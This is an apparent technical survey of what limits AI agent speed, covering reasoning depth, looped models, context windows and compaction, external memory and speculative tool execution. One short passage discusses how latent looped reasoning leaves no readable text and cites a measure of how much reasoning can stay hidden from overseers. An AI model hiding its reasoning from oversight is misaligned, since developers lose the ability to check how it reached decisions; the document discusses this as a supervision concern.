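In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) tested models on a problem where depth should matter. Each model received a graph as a scrambled list of links between numbered points and had to say which of two targets could be reached from a starting point. On the hardest graphs, a small transformer trained to write out its whole search, including dead ends, found a valid route every time. The same kind of model trained to write only the shortest route almost never did. Its success rate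 matched the 1 in 768 chance of guessing correctly at every fork. At that rate, the model would need about 530 attempts for an even chance of one success.

Three open models with 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern. They needed about 1,000 tokens of reasoning to do better than chance, and extra attempts helped only beyond that length. Mirtaheri and colleagues add that once a chain is long enough, spending tokens on more attempts helps more than lengthening the chain. They also note that their results cover only this kind of problem.

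*The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) compared independent attempts at exam questions with the same number of successive attempts, each building on the ones before. Successive attempts did better in 43 of 45 comparisons across five open models. The gap was widest for a Qwen model, which solved 76.7% of the problems from a 2025 mathematics competition with six successive attempts and 30% with six independent ones. But each attempt could use at most 4,096 tokens. This cap probably explains part of the gap, because a successive attempt could continue the previous one's unfinished work, while an independent attempt that reached the cap had to stop.

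In *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026) had models revise complete answers over many rounds. A single model revising its own work did not consistently solve more problems than the same number of independent attempts. In 53.8% of the runs, the model settled within four rounds on a set of answers that it then rarely left. Switching at random among three models solved 3.3 percentage points more problems than independent attempts did. The study did not test any frontier models.

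These results are consistent with each other if a model needs enough room to finish a line of reasoning but gains little from reviewing its answer afterward. The benefit of longer reasoning also depends on the type of task. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that on a long series of simple steps, majority voting did far worse than a chain of thought that used the same number of tokens. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that longer reasoning can even lower accuracy on questions that mostly require knowledge.

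Agents that use tools have trouble with both long serial runs and parallel attempts. *Benchmark Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) finds that long runs become unstable as their history builds up. Running several attempts makes it more likely that one is right, but the agents often fail to identify which one. Daruki, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-effective Agent Test-Time Scaling*, add that parallel search agents waste money by repeating one another's tool calls.

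### Reasoning without written tokens

A model can also gain depth without writing anything. A looped model sends its internal numbers through the same layers several times before it produces a token. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) pursue this approach in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*. According to *Solve the Loop* (2026), looped models have improved at language and reasoning tasks, but training them is harder and takes much more computing power. *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026) mentions that too many loops may also make predictions worse.

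A model that repeats all its layers four times per token still runs the repeats one after another and does roughly four times as much work per token. It finishes sooner than a model that runs its layers once only if it needs less than about a quarter as many tokens.

Reasoning that leaves no text is also harder to supervise. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) proposes using the length of the longest chain of computation between two points that people can read, such as written tokens, to measure how much reasoning can stay hidden. In an ordinary transformer, this length is proportional to the number of layers, and looping increases it. Developers who want to check how an agent reached a decision therefore have a reason to keep the slower, written form.

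### Handing the steps to a program

An agent can use a tool to carry out serial steps instead of working through every one itself. Liu and colleagues use the example of Rule 110, which updates a row of cells that are each on or off. Each cell's next state depends on its current state and those of its two neighbours. The cell turns off if all three are on, all three are off, or only the left one is on. Otherwise it turns on. These rules are enough to carry out any computation, and if TC is smaller than P, no efficient parallel method can compute a distant row directly in every case.

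Suppose a row has 100 cells and a model writes one token for each. At 100 tokens a second, each row takes a second, so a million rows take about 11.6 days. The model could instead write a short program that finishes in a few seconds. The program still computes the rows one after another, but each takes a few microseconds.

A person can write that program too. Typing out the rows by hand at ten characters a second would take 116 days without a break, ten times as long as the model. A program of 800 characters, or about 200 tokens, takes the typist 80 seconds and the model 2. If it then runs for 5 seconds, the totals are 85 seconds and 7. The model is still about 12 times as fast, but its lead has shrunk from more than three months to 78 seconds. If the program runs for ten minutes, the model finishes only about 13% faster. (Both also need time to plan the program and interpret its output.)

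A program can take over only the steps whose rules someone can state in advance. In the delivery bug example, nobody could have scripted the correction of the old test before it failed. More thinking beforehand would not necessarily have helped either. Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Thinking vs. Doing* that reasoning for longer before acting gives an agent no new information about its surroundings. A script could call the model whenever a step needed judgement, such as tracking down an unfamiliar bug or choosing the next experiment, but those steps would still run at the model's speed.

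Mang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Still Beat Agents in the Long Horizon*, tested agents on a 2022 programming contest in which people had two weeks to write a program, look at its score and decide what to change. Agents running Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had 24 hours. They improved quickly in the first few hours and then levelled off, eventually gaining less than they would have from fresh, independent attempts. The best human contestants kept improving for days and passed them by a wide margin. This is one contest with five runs per agent, and newer models might do better. But a lack of speed probably doesn't explain the result, since a single run could use up to 100 million tokens.

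## The context window as working memory

A run in that programming contest could use up to 100 million tokens, 100 times as many as fit in Claude Fable 5's context window. Over a long task, the harness has to select what stays in the window. People face a similar problem with working memory, which holds the few things they are thinking about. A context window holds far more, but models confuse similar items in it and struggle to combine many at once.

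### What fills the window

*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes how the window fills up, using OpenAI's coding agent Codex as the main example. Every request to the model begins with fixed instructions (several hundred lines in Codex) and a description of each tool's name, inputs and behaviour. The harness then adds the user's messages, the model's responses and the tool results. Tool results can be much longer than anything the model writes; a failing test suite, for example, may print thousands of lines. If the instructions and tool descriptions take 20,000 tokens and each turn adds 1,800, a 200,000-token window is full after 100 turns.

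The model uses this text through a mechanism called attention. In each layer, it computes a key and a value for every token, both of them lists of numbers. The key works like a label, and the value carries the information that the token can pass on. The newest token also has a query, which the model compares with every key to produce a score s. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, gives the standard formula for the share of attention that goes to the token with the answer:

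share = e^(s₀) ÷ (e^(s₀) + e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + …)

Here s₀ is the score of the answer's token, and s₁, s₂ and so on are the scores of all the other tokens. If e^(s₀) is 1,000 and each of 100,000 unrelated tokens contributes 0.001, the answer gets 1,000 ÷ 1,100 of the attention, or 91%. Adding one near-copy of the answer with the same score cuts the answer's share to 48%.

The model stores the keys and values so that it doesn't have to compute them again for every new token. They take up this much memory:

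bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

The 2 counts the key and the value. Each layer runs several attention heads side by side, and in many models a group of heads shares one set of keys and values. Llama-405B has 126 layers with 8 such sets in each, and 128 numbers in each key or value. At two bytes per number, that makes:

2 × 126 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 516,096 bytes

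A token of about four characters takes up half a megabyte, and a text of 100,000 tokens takes up about 52 gigabytes. The model's weights, which all users share, take up 405 gigabytes at one byte per weight. For eight users with 100,000 tokens each, the separate stores total about 413 gigabytes, and the chips must read all of it to generate one more token for each user. Long contexts therefore cancel much of the saving from serving many users at once.

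The store also saves time between turns. In the 100-turn example, rereading the whole input every turn would mean processing about 11 million tokens. If the provider keeps the store, the model processes only about 200,000. But a token's keys and values depend on all the text before it, so after a change near the start of the window, the model must recompute everything that follows.

### Seven items or four chunks

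In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put the span of immediate memory at about seven items. Nelson Cowan later argued that the limit is closer to four chunks when people cannot rehearse or regroup the material. A chunk is anything a person treats as one unit, so a chess player may remember a familiar arrangement of several pieces as one chunk. By contrast, a context window of 200,000 tokens holds about 150,000 words verbatim.

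Models also read much faster than people. A person reading 250 words a minute takes about five hours to read 100,000 tokens, or about 75,000 words. The figures in *Human-Less LLM Serving* imply that a single A100 chip could run those tokens through a model with 7 billion parameters in about ten seconds, because prefill processes many tokens at once. Comparing the tokens with one another can triple the arithmetic at this length, so a safer estimate is half a minute, which is still 600 times as fast as the person. This estimate is rough and applies to a small model on an old chip. Frontier models need far more arithmetic per token, but they run on many newer chips.

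Comparing the window only with human working memory would be unfair, though, because the window also has to serve as the agent's long-term memory of the project. A developer who has spent a year on a project knows a great deal about it without keeping it all in mind, but an agent's weights normally stay the same during a task. *Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies the stored keys and values as short-term memory, because they preserve each token in fine detail but grow with the text. The survey also covers models that compress everything they have read into a state of fixed size. This is closer to how a person remembers a long book, and in both cases the compression loses detail.

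### The advertised and the effective window

Providers advertise the largest number of tokens that a model accepts. The effective window, the length up to which the model still works well enough, depends on the task.

The decline in accuracy as the context grows is called context rot, after Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), a report on tests of 18 models. One test used 306 questions about old conversations. Each model answered them once with the full history, about 113,000 tokens on average, and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did significantly better with the short version. On one question, Claude Sonnet 4 claimed that the history did not give the dates it needed, although the dates were there.

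Chroma also hid single sentences in long collections of essays and papers and asked models about them. Accuracy fell faster with length when the question was less similar in meaning to the hidden sentence. It also fell when the text contained distractors, such as advice from a professor when the question was about advice from a classmate. The models date from 2025 or earlier and are now well behind the best ones. Chroma sells software that finds short passages for models to read, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

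Newer results are much better for simple lookups. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, filled the window of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with invented drug facts, each linking a numbered compound and a numbered target to a measurement. The model answered 99% to 100% of questions correctly at every size up to 7,000 facts, which took up 97.5% of its 200,000-token window. At about 7,400 facts, the text no longer fitted and every request failed. Tirmazi and colleagues put 15,000 web addresses, about 500,000 tokens, in the window of Claude Opus 4.8 and asked it whether particular addresses were on the list. It was wrong 2% of the time.

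Both tests require an exact match with a name or address in the question, which is about the easiest use of a context window. For exact matching, the effective window can be almost as large as the advertised one. It can be much smaller when an agent has to combine details from different parts of a long conversation, or when the window contains several versions of the same fact.

### Similar items

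An agent's context window often contains several versions of the same fact. An agent that edits a file four times may have five versions of it in the window, along with the results of every test run. Only the latest version is correct, but the earlier ones look almost the same. Psychologists call this kind of confusion proactive interference, because older memories get in the way of newer ones.

*Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) tested this with a stream of updates to 46 categories. The entry for "visual art", for example, might change from Braque to Pollock and then to Basquiat. Each category received between 3 and 400 updates, in random order, and the model had to give the latest entry for each. Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates, so going from 4 to 40 lowered it about as much as going from 40 to 400. The medium-sized models started with perfect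 scores, but all except one fell to zero at 400 updates. The largest models declined more slowly and remained fairly accurate. Most wrong answers were earlier entries from the right category.

Wang and Sun also kept the input length constant and varied only the number of rival entries, and accuracy still fell. Larger models resisted interference better, but the size of the context window made no significant difference. Telling the models to ignore the old entries hardly helped. *Learning to Forget* (2026) proposes a remedy inspired by how sleep consolidates human memories.

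People are less vulnerable in one respect, because in earlier psychology experiments their accuracy stopped falling after a certain amount of interference. This may be because they can detach an old item from its label before learning a new one. But it does not show that people would do better on the same test, since few could follow a stream of 18,400 entries (400 updates to each of 46 categories) without taking notes.

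Liu tried to separate the effect of length from that of competition between similar statements in five models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Each model had to find a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a longer text. Padding the text with random words, numbers or a repeated sentence barely reduced accuracy, and one model still answered at least 96% of the questions correctly at 32,000 tokens. When statements in the same format filled the same space, that model's accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%.

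The first finding is good evidence that length alone does little harm to simple lookups, at least in small models. The second is weaker because some of the added statements gave a different code for the same river and nothing in the text marked one as correct, so even a perfect reader would have had to guess. Wang and Sun avoided this problem by always asking for the latest entry. Still, Liu's advice to remove contradictory statements from the window before worrying about its length is sensible. For example, a harness could delete the old versions of a file, or the agent could use another turn to reopen the file.

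### Many facts at once

Some questions depend on the whole text, such as whether most of a shop's reviews are positive. Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lost in Transmission* that models fail at such questions because they can pass only a little information from one part of the text to another.

Their theoretical model, the bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO), cuts the input into a beginning and an end at an arbitrary point. The part of the system that gives the answer sees the whole end, but it can learn about the beginning in only two ways:

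- a message of at most a bits, written without any knowledge of the end;
- at most b tokens from the beginning, chosen with knowledge of the end.

A problem is BAPO-easy if some fixed a and b are enough for inputs of any length, wherever the cut falls, and BAPO-hard if a and b must grow with the input. Looking up one item is easy, because the system can pick out the right token once it has seen the question. Deciding whether a string of bits contains more ones than zeros is hard, because the message must include a running count, which needs more bits as the string gets longer. Deciding whether a route connects two points in a network is harder still, and the best known general method passes on everything before the cut.

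Counting the ones shows that this limit differs from the limit on depth. A single majority gate can solve the problem, so it is well within TC0, the class of problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve. In theory, a transformer has enough layers for it. Yet Schnabel and colleagues found that GPT-4o and the Claude and Gemini models they tested did well on easy problems but failed on fairly small examples of hard problems like this one.

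The theory explains the pattern of the failures better than it explains their size. Counting the ones in a string of a million bits takes a message of only about 20 bits, so a problem that is hard in this sense may need very little information. The claim that real models have a small, fixed bandwidth is a hypothesis based on these experiments, and newer models may have more bandwidth.

Chain of thought removes the limit in principle. Schnabel and colleagues prove that a system with a message of 2 bits and access to 3 tokens can solve any problem a computer can solve, if it may write down intermediate results. It works in small steps that each need only a little of the earlier text. A person with four chunks of working memory and a notepad can do much the same. The reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did very well on the hard problems this way, but they used a very large number of tokens,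 so working around the memory limit takes longer.

### Compaction

When the window is nearly full, the harness shortens its contents. Tirmazi and colleagues describe how current coding agents do this:

1. The harness starts compaction when the text passes a threshold, such as 95% of the window. Codex has a separate threshold for each model, and users of Google's Gemini CLI can set their own.
2. Some harnesses try cheaper measures first. Claude Code compresses long tool results, and OpenCode can remove old ones.
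3. The harness sends the history to the model and asks for a summary.
4. The summary replaces the history, and the agent continues from there.
5. The next compaction summarises this summary together with the newer work.

Codex shows users a warning that "long threads and multiple compactions can cause the model to be less accurate". The agent often keeps the full history on disk and could write a fresh summary from it on every turn, but that would take far too long. Tirmazi and colleagues consider a coding session with 800,000 tokens of history. Claude Fable 5 writes about 65 tokens a second, so a 100,000-token summary would take about 26 minutes and cost $13. A 2,000-token summary would take half a minute but leave out much more.

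The model has to write the summary before anyone knows what the agent will need later. For example, an agent finds the cause of an error, changes the code and runs tests that print enough text to trigger compaction. The agent may not know what still fails if the summary omits the test results, and it may never apply the fix if the summary omits the decision about it.

Tirmazi and colleagues prove that summarizing a context before seeing the question is equivalent to a known problem in computer science, in which Alice has some data and sends Bob a single message, which he must use to answer a question Alice has not seen. The shortest summary that keeps errors below a given rate is exactly as long as the shortest message that does so. Known minimum lengths for these messages therefore also apply to summaries, however good the model that writes them.

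A test of how close a real system comes to the minimum used Anthropic's compaction service to summarise the 15,000 web addresses with Opus 4.8. The instructions stated that the summary would be used only to check whether an address had been on the list. In three runs, the model working from the summary gave wrong answers 50.5%, 53.5% and 55.5% of the time, no better than chance. With the full list in its context window, it had been wrong 2% of the time. A Bloom filter (a compact table of bits designed for such questions) the same size as the summary would have been wrong about a third of the time.

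The prose summaries were bound to do badly because they were only about 1,800 characters long and described the list in general terms, noting, for example, that it contained many fake PayPal pages. At one bit per character, a summary of that length carries about an eighth of a bit per address. Tirmazi and colleagues give the lowest possible error rate as ½ × 2^(−B/N) for B bits and N addresses, which here is about 46%. The experiment shows that a short summary cannot replace an exact list, but most tasks depend on far fewer details, so it does not show that compaction loses everything an agent needs.

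Zahn and Chana tested compaction on their drug facts with four models, asking each to shorten the text by a given factor and then answer questions from the summary:

| Text shortened by a factor of | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no compaction) | 100% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| 2 | 25% | 10% | 80% | 0% |
| 5 | 0% | 20% | 45% | 20% |
| 10 | 0% | 5% | 15% | 0% |
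| 20 | 0% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Zahn and Chana conclude that the loss comes from storing facts as prose, not from any particular model. The table only partly supports this. A summary that copied half the facts word for word and dropped the rest would score about 50% at a factor of two, but three of the four models did much worse. These three lost facts that would have fit, so better instructions or better models could probably improve the results.

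In an earlier result from the same paper, a model compressed 2,000 facts into 3,000 characters and then answered 40% of 20 questions correctly. This is hard to believe, because even at ten characters per fact, the summary has room for only 300 facts, or 15% of them. The much lower scores in the table are more plausible.

Losing a rule can do more damage than losing a fact. Zahn and Chana also placed 20 unusual project decisions in a simulated 88-turn conversation. One was to retry a failed request seven times instead of the usual three, and another was to avoid the popular database Redis because the client had vetoed it. After one round of compaction, 91% of the decisions survived intact. That fell to 62% after two rounds and 46% after three.

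When a fact about a drug was missing, the model usually said it did not have the information. When a project decision was missing, it used the usual default and gave no sign of doubt. An agent might therefore add Redis to the client's system and report that the work was complete. Someone who remembered the veto would have to notice the mistake, and the agent would then have to undo the work built on it. The compaction in this test was simulated, and Zahn and Chana were promoting a rival way to store information, so real harnesses may lose fewer decisions.

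### Memory outside the window

An agent can also keep information outside the context window and fetch it when necessary. Lin, Pao and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Native Computing Architecture*, compare this to virtual memory, which lets a computer keep most of a program's data on disk and load pieces into main memory as the program needs them. Just as the program has to pause while the data arrives, an agent usually has to take another turn to fetch information.

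The simplest external memory is a file of notes. In the delivery bug example, opening a file took a turn of 7.5 seconds. If an agent works through 200 such turns and needs to look up an old note once for every five of them, the 40 extra turns add five minutes to a 25-minute job. The agent can save some of this time by opening several notes in the same turn. It can also write a note in the same turn as another tool call, which adds only the time it takes to generate the note.

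People usually lose more time to a gap in memory than agents do. A person takes 20 minutes to reread 5,000 words, while a model can read them in about a second. The agent spends most of its 7.5 seconds writing the request.

Notes are useful only if the agent can find the right one. A common solution is retrieval, in which a program searches a large collection for the passages closest in meaning to a question and adds them to the window. Zahn and Chana found that a standard retrieval system answered every question correctly with up to 10,000 drug facts, more than the model's window could hold. But similar items cause trouble in retrieval, as they do inside the window. When the collection contained groups of nearly identical documents, the search ranked the right one first only 20% of the time.

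Zahn and Chana's alternative stores each fact in a database under an exact label made from the fact's subject and property. A small model turns the question into a label, the database returns the matching fact, and a larger model writes the answer. This took two model calls in sequence, but the larger model read only about 300 tokens. With 7,000 facts, each question cost $0.002, compared with $0.57 when all the facts were in the context window. Every lookup worked when the questions had standard wording, but one in five failed when the wording was unusual. After a failed lookup, an agent has to try another label, which takes another turn.

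An agent can also hand part of the work to a helper agent with its own window. Suppose a helper takes 20 turns to read 60,000 tokens of code and returns a report of 500 tokens. The main agent's window grows by little more than the report, so it fills up much more slowly. But if the main agent has nothing else to do in the meantime, it waits 150 seconds at 7.5 seconds per turn, and it also has to write the instructions and read the report. The report is a summary too, with the same weakness as any other. If it omits a detail that later turns out to matter, someone has to read the code again. (Running many helpers at once brings its own problems of coordination.)

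All three methods work only if the agent detects that something is missing. A computer with virtual memory does this automatically, because the hardware signals a fault whenever a program tries to access data that is not in main memory. An agent that has lost the decision about Redis gets no such signal and has no reason to open its notes. It is safer for the harness to repeat rules like this one in the fixed instructions on every turn. Twenty short rules would take up perhaps 400 tokens, or 0.2% of a 200,000-token window.

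## Waiting for tools

In the delivery bug example, the agent spent 85 of its 120 seconds waiting for tools. The model could not work ahead, because its next step depended on the test results.

In *TomasuLLM*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) call such a delay an observation stall. They analysed 212 recorded runs of Claude and Codex agents on SWE-Marathon, a set of very long programming tasks. An average run took 242 turns and spent 9,315 seconds (about 2.6 hours) running tools, and making calls in parallel saved 54 seconds.

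### Few calls run side by side

When a model requests several tool calls in one response, the harness can run them all at once. On SWE-Marathon, however, fewer than one turn in ten contained more than one call. The agents made an average of 266 calls in 242 turns.

Even when calls share a turn, running them at the same time may save very little. The time saved is the sum of their durations minus the longest one. Opening a file in 0.3 seconds during a 42-second test run saves 0.3 seconds, so a turn needs at least two slow calls to save much time. This may be why the saving on SWE-Marathon was under 1%, even though independent calls are not that rare. *SPORK* (Bai, Lv and colleagues, 2026) reports that on two common benchmarks, GAIA and SWE-bench, 15% to 25% of tool calls could run at the same time as the call before them.

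Agents wait partly because many of them follow a pattern called ReAct, in which the model writes a thought, makes a call and reads the result before it writes the next thought. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, point out that this sequence prevents independent calls from running in parallel. They describe newer systems that first draw up a plan as a graph showing which steps need another step's result. Such a plan works well when the agent can list the steps in advance. For example, comparing the price of a camera at five shops takes five independent searches. An agent can rarely list the steps in advance for a bug fix like the one for the delivery charge.

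An agent may also make calls one after another that don't depend on each other. Yu and colleagues traced which files six consecutive calls read and changed in one run, where an agent was building a clone of the chat program Slack. The longest chain of dependent calls contained only four of the six. Some of the work could have started earlier, but the model had not yet issued the calls for it.

### The share of time spent waiting

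Bai and colleagues timed a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on three sets of tasks. Tools took 19% of the elapsed time on GAIA, whose questions require web searches, and 37% on BrowseComp, whose answers are deliberately hard to find online. They took 16% on tau2-bench, where an agent looks up records in company databases, partly because the experiment used simulated databases that took at least two seconds to answer. Bai and colleagues also cite a range of 35% to 61% from Sui and colleagues, who developed PASTE, a system that predicts tool calls.

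Programming agents wait about as much. Yu and colleagues measured 35% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and 40% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. On 18 SWE-Marathon tasks, the share ranged from 3.6% on a decoder for the Zstd compression format to 74% on a task called Parameter golf, with a mean of 24% and a median of 12%.

A few slow calls account for much of the waiting. Half the calls on BrowseComp took less than 1.2 seconds, but one in twenty took 70 seconds or more. An average SWE-Marathon run included 31 calls of at least 30 seconds. Tasks that involved training a model or reorganising existing code had 22 to 75 of these calls, while tasks that involved cloning a program had almost none.

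Other studies report a lower share of running time for tools. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) attributes 71% to 98% of the running time to the model. *DynAMO* (2026), which tests a system for managing industrial equipment, attributes about 91% to the model and the coordination of its steps, and 9% to tools. Its first measurements listed tool time as zero because nobody had timed the tools. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) attributes 13% to 48% to tools, depending on the task and the harness, and up to another 9% to the harness's own work.

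Part of the disagreement comes from what each study counts as a tool. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) finds that tools on the agent's own machine take 39% of the time in programming tasks and 62% when the agent answers questions from a local collection of documents. For web search the figure is only 10.5%, but this leaves out the time the agent spends waiting for the search service, which runs on somebody else's computers. That wait takes up most of the time.

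Studies also start timing at different points. *AgentCgroup* (2026) includes the time it takes to set up an isolated environment and launch the agent. On programming tasks that lasted roughly 5 to 11 minutes, this start-up took 31% to 48% of the total time, while the tools took 13% to 24%. An agent that works on a project for ten hours may start up only once, so start-up accounts for much more of the time in short jobs.

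### What a faster model changes

All of these shares depend on the speed of the model. If the model becomes faster and the tools do not, Amdahl's law limits the overall speedup:

| Share of time in tools | Speedup with a model 50 times faster | Speedup with an instant model |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6% (Zstd decoder) | 18.1 | 27.8 |
| 16% (tau2-bench) | 5.7 | 6.3 |
| 19% (GAIA) | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| 37% (BrowseComp) | 2.6 | 2.7 |
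| 74% (Parameter golf) | 1.3 | 1.4 |

A 50-fold increase in generation speed is plausible for a model of this size. The Qwen model took about 1.5 seconds to write 50 tokens, or 33 tokens a second. Fifty times that is about 1,700 tokens a second, slightly faster than the Cerebras demonstration. Tools would then take up 97% of the remaining time on BrowseComp, so further increases in chip speed would save almost no time.

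Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, raised this problem in his conversation with Dally at GTC in March 2026. According to Computer Weekly, he noted that human developers rarely worry about how long a C compiler takes to start, but that traditional tools will cause serious delays for agents that work much faster than people. (A compiler translates a program into instructions that a computer can run.)

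Suppose a compiler takes 0.2 seconds to start, and a developer uses it after every two minutes of work. The start-up takes less than 0.2% of the developer's time. An agent 50 times as fast would use the compiler after every 2.4 seconds of work, and the same start-up would take nearly 8% of its time.

Dean said that coding tools are already changing and that business software must change too, so that agents can use code to extract information from spreadsheets and documents. Huang makes a similar case in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing*. He expects AI to use software made for people, including Excel, Photoshop and chip-design programs, and argues that all of it has to become much faster. He has an interest in saying so, because Nvidia sells the chips that would speed it up, but the table supports his argument wherever tools take a large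 share of the time.

Waiting also ties up expensive hardware. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* notes that an agent's stored data may stay in a chip's memory during long waits. A provider that serves Llama-405B with 100,000 tokens of text must either leave 52 gigabytes of memory idle during a 42-second test run or free the space and spend time restoring the data afterwards.

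### Guessing the next call

In speculative tool execution, the harness starts a predicted tool call before the model has asked for it, and discards the result if the prediction was wrong. SPORK, the system that Bai and colleagues built, gets its predictions from the agent's own model. Each turn works like this:

1. The model starts to write its reasoning.
2. After the first token, the software sends the same model a second request, which contains the same text plus the opening of a tool call. The model completes this call without finishing its reasoning first.
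3. The software checks how much probability the model gave to each token in the tool's name. If the lowest figure is below 90%, it tries again later, when more of the reasoning is available.
4. Once the figure is high enough, the software runs the predicted call while the model is still writing its reasoning.
5. When the model writes its real call, the software compares the two. If the tool and all the arguments match exactly, the early result is ready to use. Otherwise the software discards it and runs the real call as usual.

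The right tool is fairly easy to predict. After a single token of reasoning, the Qwen model guessed it correctly 75% to 99.6% of the time across five benchmarks. The arguments are much harder to predict. On GAIA, the model guessed every argument correctly only 7.6% of the time at the start of the reasoning, 61% after four fifths of it and 97.5% at the end. A later guess is more accurate but leaves less time to run the tool early. With the probability check, SPORK could use its guess on about 37% of the turns with a tool call.

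On GAIA, SPORK cut the 95th-percentile time, which only the slowest 5% of questions exceed, by 18%, from 131.9 seconds to 108.1. The median fell by 10%. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that the agent answers with Wikipedia searches, the 95th-percentile time fell by only about 6%, because each search took 0.9 seconds on average. Accuracy either improved or stayed within one percentage point of the original.

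SPORK runs only read-only tools, such as searches, ahead of time because it cannot undo a wrong call that changes something. It also needs access to the model's probabilities and serving software, which providers of closed models do not offer in the necessary form.

SPORK is also limited because it can overlap a wait only with the writing that remains in the same turn, and this limit matters more as models get faster. If a turn has G seconds of writing and W seconds of waiting, even a perfect guess at the start cuts the time from G + W to the longer of the two. The turn can therefore become at most twice as fast, and only when G and W are equal.

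Suppose the model writes for 10 seconds and then waits 10 seconds for the tool, so that a perfect guess cuts the turn from 20 seconds to 10. If the model becomes 50 times faster, it writes for 0.2 seconds, and the same guess cuts the turn only from 10.2 seconds to 10. Bai and colleagues saw this effect when they turned off the model's chain of thought on tau2-bench. The model then wrote for less than a second per turn, and SPORK slowed the agent to 0.79 times its normal speed. A guess also saves little when the wait is long. On BrowseComp, the average wait was 8.9 seconds, but a correct guess hid only about one second.

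### Running several calls ahead

TomasuLLM, the system that Yu and colleagues built, predicts calls in later turns, so it can overlap one wait with another. Its name refers to Robert Tomasulo, who in 1967 published a method that lets a processor execute instructions out of order. The system works in five steps:

1. While a tool is running, a small model drafts the call that the main model will probably make next.
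2. Another model predicts what that call will return, so that the small model can draft a further call without waiting.
3. The system runs each drafted call in a private copy of the project. It records every file that the call reads, changes or fails to find.
4. When the main model makes its next call, the system checks that the draft matches it, that the files the draft read are still the same, that the recorded result is intact and that any changes can still go into the project.
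5. If the draft passes, the main model receives the result and the changes take effect. If it fails, the system deletes the copy and runs the call normally.

The main model never receives the predicted result from step 2. If the prediction is wrong, the system drops any later drafts that relied on it but can still use the call it ran.

Some tool calls cannot run before the main model requests them. The system never runs an edit drafted by the small model, because an edit's contents depend on what the main model has just read, and the small model would have to guess them. The system also waits for the main model's request before it restarts a server, submits finished work or sends anything over the network. It can prepare a copy for testing the restarted server, but the test must wait for the restart.

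Under these rules, there is almost no time to save in the delivery bug example. The first test run has to wait for the corrected line of code, and the second has to wait for the corrected test. The search and the file opening take half a second each, less than the one to three seconds the system typically needs to prepare and check even a simple copy.

Other tasks have more waiting that the system can hide. The average speedup was 1.31 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, 1.35 on 28 from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 1.27 on 18 from SWE-Marathon. Speedups on the SWE-Marathon tasks ranged from 1.03 to 2.07. Those that spent more than 40% of their time in tools averaged 1.60, and those that spent less than 15% averaged 1.07. The agent solved 41.7% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks both with and without the system. An audit of 4,010 calls found no case in which the system had accepted a wrong result.

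Only 42% of the drafts passed every check in a separate test, so long calls probably provide most of the gain. The system favours them by running long tests first. Yu and colleagues calculate that it reaches 81% to 96% of the maximum speedup that the dependencies between calls allow. But their maximum for each benchmark assumes that all the tool time can be hidden and that edits and restarts never prevent this, so the true maximum is probably lower.

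The paper also compares TomasuLLM with PASTE, which looks for recurring patterns in records of earlier runs. PASTE had an average speedup of 1.16 on SWE-Marathon. The comparison used the researchers' own reconstruction of PASTE because the original code was not available. The reconstruction predicted only the next call and ran it only if it had no side effects. The original system may do better.

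Speculation uses a lot of hardware. TomasuLLM's drafting models needed 1,480 seconds of chip time per task, compared with 1,640 for the main model. A company could use the same chips to run ordinary agents and finish almost twice as many tasks, instead of finishing each task about a fifth sooner. TomasuLLM therefore makes sense mainly when somebody is waiting for one particular result.

### Waits that engineers can shorten

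For the delivery bug, a simpler remedy is to divide the test suite among several machines. If it splits evenly among six, each run takes 7 seconds instead of 42, and the whole job takes 50 seconds instead of 120. This requires no predictions, but some test suites contain one long test that can't be split.

Engineers can also reduce start-up time by keeping environments ready. Yu and colleagues found that creating a full snapshot of an environment took 10 to 60 seconds, while making a copy for a call that only reads files took 0.08 seconds. The start-up times reported in *AgentCgroup* could probably be much shorter.

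Other delays occur outside the tool's own execution. *TraceLab* (2026) examines 253,391 tool calls by Codex, which took 418 hours in total, and nearly a fifth of that time was this kind of delay. For ordinary commands it made up much more, 64 of 98 hours, and at least four fifths of it fell on the slowest tenth of the commands. *TraceLab* suggests that these commands were waiting for approval by a person or an automatic check. This is a hypothesis, because the measurement also includes scheduling and the time needed to start a command line. If it is right, developers could save time by approving safe commands in advance, though somebody would have to decide which commands are safe.

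An agent's developer has less control over tools that run on other people's computers. In *EffGen* (2026), a calculator built into the agent's software answers in 0.07 milliseconds, while the time a web search takes depends on the outside service. Websites may also require a login or limit how many pages a visitor can load in a minute. Such a limit is technically easy to lift, but the site's owner usually set it on purpose and may see no benefit in lifting it for agents.

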